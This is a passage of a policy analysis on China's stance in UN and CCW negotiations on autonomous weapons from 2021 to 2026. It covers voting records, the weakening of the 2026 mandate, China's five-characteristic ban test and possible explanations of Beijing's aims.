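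China is willing to use majority votes in the General Assembly for its own proposals. In 2021, 2022 and 2024 the Assembly adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on the peaceful use of science and technology. Shen said the 2024 draft was meant to protect every country's right to such use, address the security risks, and strengthen the UN's role through dialogue. In the same speech he criticised "exclusive groups" and "technological barriers", which suggests that Western restrictions on technology exports were among China's concerns.

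The 2024 resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, was far from a consensus text. The First Committee voted 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions, to keep one contested paragraph, according to the UN General Assembly's report on the committee's work. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 2 December 2024 by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions, according to the voting record. A year earlier, only four countries had voted against the autonomous weapons resolution on which China abstained.

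This doesn't contradict what China said in 2013. It objected then to adopting an arms control treaty by vote, and the resolutions on peaceful uses create no rules on weapons and bind nobody. But the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons doesn't create rules or bind anybody either. The difference between a treaty and a recommendation can explain why China would oppose an Assembly treaty on autonomous weapons, but not why it withheld support from a request for governments' views.

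For that, China has to rely on its complaint about parallel talks. It could point out that the expert group was already working on autonomous weapons, while no single body was drafting rules on peaceful uses. There is some evidence that the concern is genuine, since Shen also wanted the UN working group on cyber security to lead to a "single-track" mechanism. But that group is open to every UN member, so a dislike of parallel talks doesn't always lead China to the smaller forum. The peaceful-uses resolutions also partly overlap with existing forums. The 2024 text opens by recalling the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members discuss peaceful uses at their own conferences. China evidently thought that an Assembly dialogue could add to those discussions without undermining them, which is what Austria and its supporters said about autonomous weapons.

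## What the talks of 2025 and 2026 show about consensus and China's aims

China's case for the CCW assumes that the convention's members can eventually agree on rules there. In November 2025, they cut their annual session from three days to one, skipped the general debate and finished after 31 minutes, according to Varella (2025) in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. Arthur Kafeero of Uganda presided on the understanding that the meeting would be short. According to the official report (United Nations, 2025), the meeting's only purpose was to take the procedural decisions needed to continue work in 2026.

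The parties couldn't settle who would preside over the Review Conference. Eastern European states gave up their turn, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which was next, never nominated anyone. Western states finally nominated Julien Thöni of Switzerland in June 2026, five months before the conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript. Still, the short meeting set the dates of the expert group's last two sessions and left little opportunity to repeat the procedural disputes of earlier years.

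Supporters of a treaty used the meeting to show how many they were. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted, on behalf of 44 states, the offer to negotiate that 42 states had made in September. The 44 included France, Germany and Pakistan, but not China.

### The expert group's report

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the outcome to the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to a later United Nations transcript, he called it "a monumental result".

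The agreed elements begin by characterising autonomous weapons and affirm that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to them. The elements require people to exercise judgement and control, and specify how. They also cover responsibility for what a weapon does and ways of reducing risk, including a requirement that people can understand the weapon's likely effects.

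Austria was more critical, telling the committee that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. It named neither the delegations nor the paragraphs. Løvold calls the report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. His reports are published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but Austria's complaint supports his claim that the report was weakened.

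The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus what to do next. It did not recommend negotiations. Russia could therefore agree to the elements as a non-binding description of good practice. It welcomed the report but told the same committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

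### How the mandate changed

By late October, governments had two proposals for the next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, Løvold reported. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also leading to a draft protocol, according to Løvold.

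The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a procedural dispute. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observer organisations speak, as Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported the day before. Russia then blocked the agenda. When delegates turned to Schialer's proposal, a clear majority supported it, and about a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline. The text nevertheless grew weaker with almost every draft, as Løvold recounts:

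| When | What the group would do | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | Schialer's starting point |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Delegations disputed all the main terms |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | The text would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
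| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption that the result would be a protocol disappeared |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer said whether any of it would be binding |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared |

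Most of these changes were concessions by the majority to Russia and the United States. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. That would explain why Russia still objected at two in the morning, when the text no longer included a promise of a treaty.

Dropping the word "protocol" probably matters more than dropping "negotiate". In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the CCW's expert group has until 2028 to write an "instrument" whose legal status is still open.

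### Progress or failure?

According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026), Thöni said the next stage would make clear which weapons international humanitarian law prohibits and which it allows states to regulate. His statement goes further than the text, which no longer referred to prohibitions and restrictions when delegates adopted it.

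Comparison with the previous mandate gives the optimists some support. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the 2023 mandate, under which the group had to "consider and formulate" a set of elements. On the Thursday evening, some delegations wanted to restore that phrase but did not succeed. The group must now write a whole instrument, starting from elements that every party has accepted.

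Campaigners compared the outcome with what most governments had asked for. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said that states had put the problem off for two more years. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), "We must take the issue elsewhere". It had stopped expecting the CCW to produce a treaty.

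Binding rules are possible under consensus, since the CCW adopted a protocol as recently as 2003. But in 2026 Russia and the United States, two of the strongest military powers, didn't want one. The majority's concessions persuaded them to agree to more talks but didn't change their minds about a protocol. If the group finishes a text by 2028, the parties will still have to decide whether to adopt it as a protocol, and both countries can object again. The campaigners' reading therefore seems closer to the truth on binding rules, although September's report and November's mandate show that the parties can still reach some agreements.

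### China's part in the 2026 talks

China spoke only briefly at the preparatory committee in September. It welcomed the expert group's report and said it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention. It expected the Review Conference to negotiate "a mutually acceptable mandate" by consensus, but did not say whether that mandate should lead to a treaty.

This put China between Austria and Russia on the need for new rules. Austria asked for a negotiating mandate, while Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China's position also left it free to accept almost any outcome. The United Kingdom was just as vague about negotiations, so China isn't the only military power to be cautious about them.

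China's conduct in November is harder to establish. Løvold doesn't mention China and names only Russia and the United States as weakening the mandate, as do the activists in the ABC News report. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots said that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument and gave the United States, Israel and Russia as examples (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). China was therefore probably not a leading opponent of a protocol. But delegates did much of the drafting behind closed doors, and these accounts can't show whether China argued for stronger wording or let other states object.

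### What China would ban

The significance of China's support for a treaty depends on which weapons the treaty would prohibit. China's working paper of July 2022 (China, 2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon and, following the model of the protocol on blinding lasers, proposes a ban on weapons that have all five.

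Suppose an army launches a drone with an explosive charge over a battlefield. The drone's software searches for armoured vehicles and attacks those it finds without human approval. An operator watches and can call the drone back at any time.

| Characteristic | Meaning in China's paper | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough lethal payload, and the means to use it | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguable: nobody approves the target, but the operator can intervene |
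| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the operation once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it can tell armoured vehicles from other things |
| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations | No, if its software stays the same |

This drone's recall function alone would exempt it from China's ban. The drone could also count as acceptable, because China allows a "high degree of autonomy" in weapons that remain under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with the laws of war.

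If the army removes the recall function, the ban still doesn't apply, because the drone neither kills indiscriminately nor evolves. But the drone no longer fits the acceptable category, which requires that people be able to suspend the weapon. Some weapons therefore fit neither of China's two categories, and the paper doesn't specify what should happen to them. It also doesn't specify how to classify a drone that its operator can normally recall but that loses contact when the enemy jams its radio.

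A weapon with all five characteristics would be of little use to a commander, who could neither stop it nor predict what it would attack. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so banning such weapons would do little to restrict an army that obeys that law. China says its list is "not limited to" these five characteristics, but if a weapon must have every one on the list to be banned, adding more would narrow the ban further.

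Other proposals would prohibit much more. Edwards reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those that people can't adequately understand, predict or control. If the drone hunted soldiers instead of vehicles, Türk's ban would cover it even with the recall function, while China's would not.

China's rules for acceptable weapons could matter more than its ban. A requirement that people can always suspend a weapon would rule out some designs that armies might want, especially for places where radio contact is unreliable. However, the paper lets each country choose its own measures according to its "national situation". This resembles Russia's position that states should choose their own forms of human control.

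### Three explanations of China's aims

China says it wants rules that the major military powers will accept and keep. Its record in the CCW partly supports this. China (2025) points out that it belongs to all five protocols and donates every year to the convention's support staff. China proposed a ban years before the General Assembly took up the subject, and in September 2026 it endorsed developing rules when Russia saw no need for any.

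China's response to the elements agreed that month doesn't fit this explanation well. China had wanted states to settle a working characterisation and the scope of regulation before negotiating, and the expert group had now agreed on a characterisation. China welcomed the report but didn't say that conditions had matured or were even closer to maturing. It could reply that the scope was still open, and the November dispute over whether a protocol should create new rules or restate old ones supports that. Even so, if China was waiting for these conditions, it might have been expected to mention that one of them had been met.

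Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, is more suspicious. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), he argues that China's position leaves room for its armed forces to develop military AI. He says China kept its five-part test unchanged through the expert group's 2025 sessions and that the test excludes many weapons China is developing. He also reports that China abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution.

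Mako's argument is stronger on the definition than on delay. If states adopted China's ban, China could keep nearly everything it is likely to want, so it has no obvious reason to delay a treaty of that kind. It would have a reason to delay a broader one, such as Türk's. The demand for mature conditions may therefore protect the same freedom as the narrow definition, by delaying a treaty until states are willing to accept that definition.

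A third possibility is that China gains credit with governments that want a treaty while Russia and the United States block one. Mako also comes close to this view when he calls China's stance comfortable and says it lets Beijing voice humanitarian principles without giving up autonomous weapons under human supervision. The 2026 talks fit this explanation well, since Russia and the United States took the blame for weakening both texts.

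But China has passed up easy chances to earn such credit. It did not join the 44 states that were ready to negotiate, even though Russia was certain to object. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed a non-binding statement on human control, clear command and risk assessment. China and the United States declined, according to BTW Media. China asks for human control in its own papers, and signing would have created no legal obligation. It may have objected to setting such principles outside the UN, which would fit its insistence on the Convention as the forum, or it may have been reluctant to accept even voluntary limits that other governments had drafted.

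China may sincerely want a ban on weapons it has no intention of building, and may also enjoy the credit for proposing one. The evidence so far better supports the view that China wants a narrow ban than the view that it wants strict rules or plans to prevent all rules.

The expert group's work in 2027 and 2028 should provide better evidence of China's aims. If China wants rules that restrain the major powers, it could propose the text of a protocol and accept a ban that covers some weapons its own forces would find useful. It could also offer inspections, having complained in 1981 that the convention had none. If it wants to delay rules, it will probably set new conditions as states meet the old ones. One could be the call in its 2022 paper for "more specific evaluation criteria" on autonomy and evolution.

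China could support treaty language that Russia is bound to reject without giving anything up, so its support would prove little about its aims. Its response to a proposal for a conference under Article 8 would be better evidence, because China couldn't object that the conference was in the wrong forum. If China agreed, the case that it is stalling would be much weaker. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since China could say that a conference opposed by Russia and the United States would not produce rules that they would keep.
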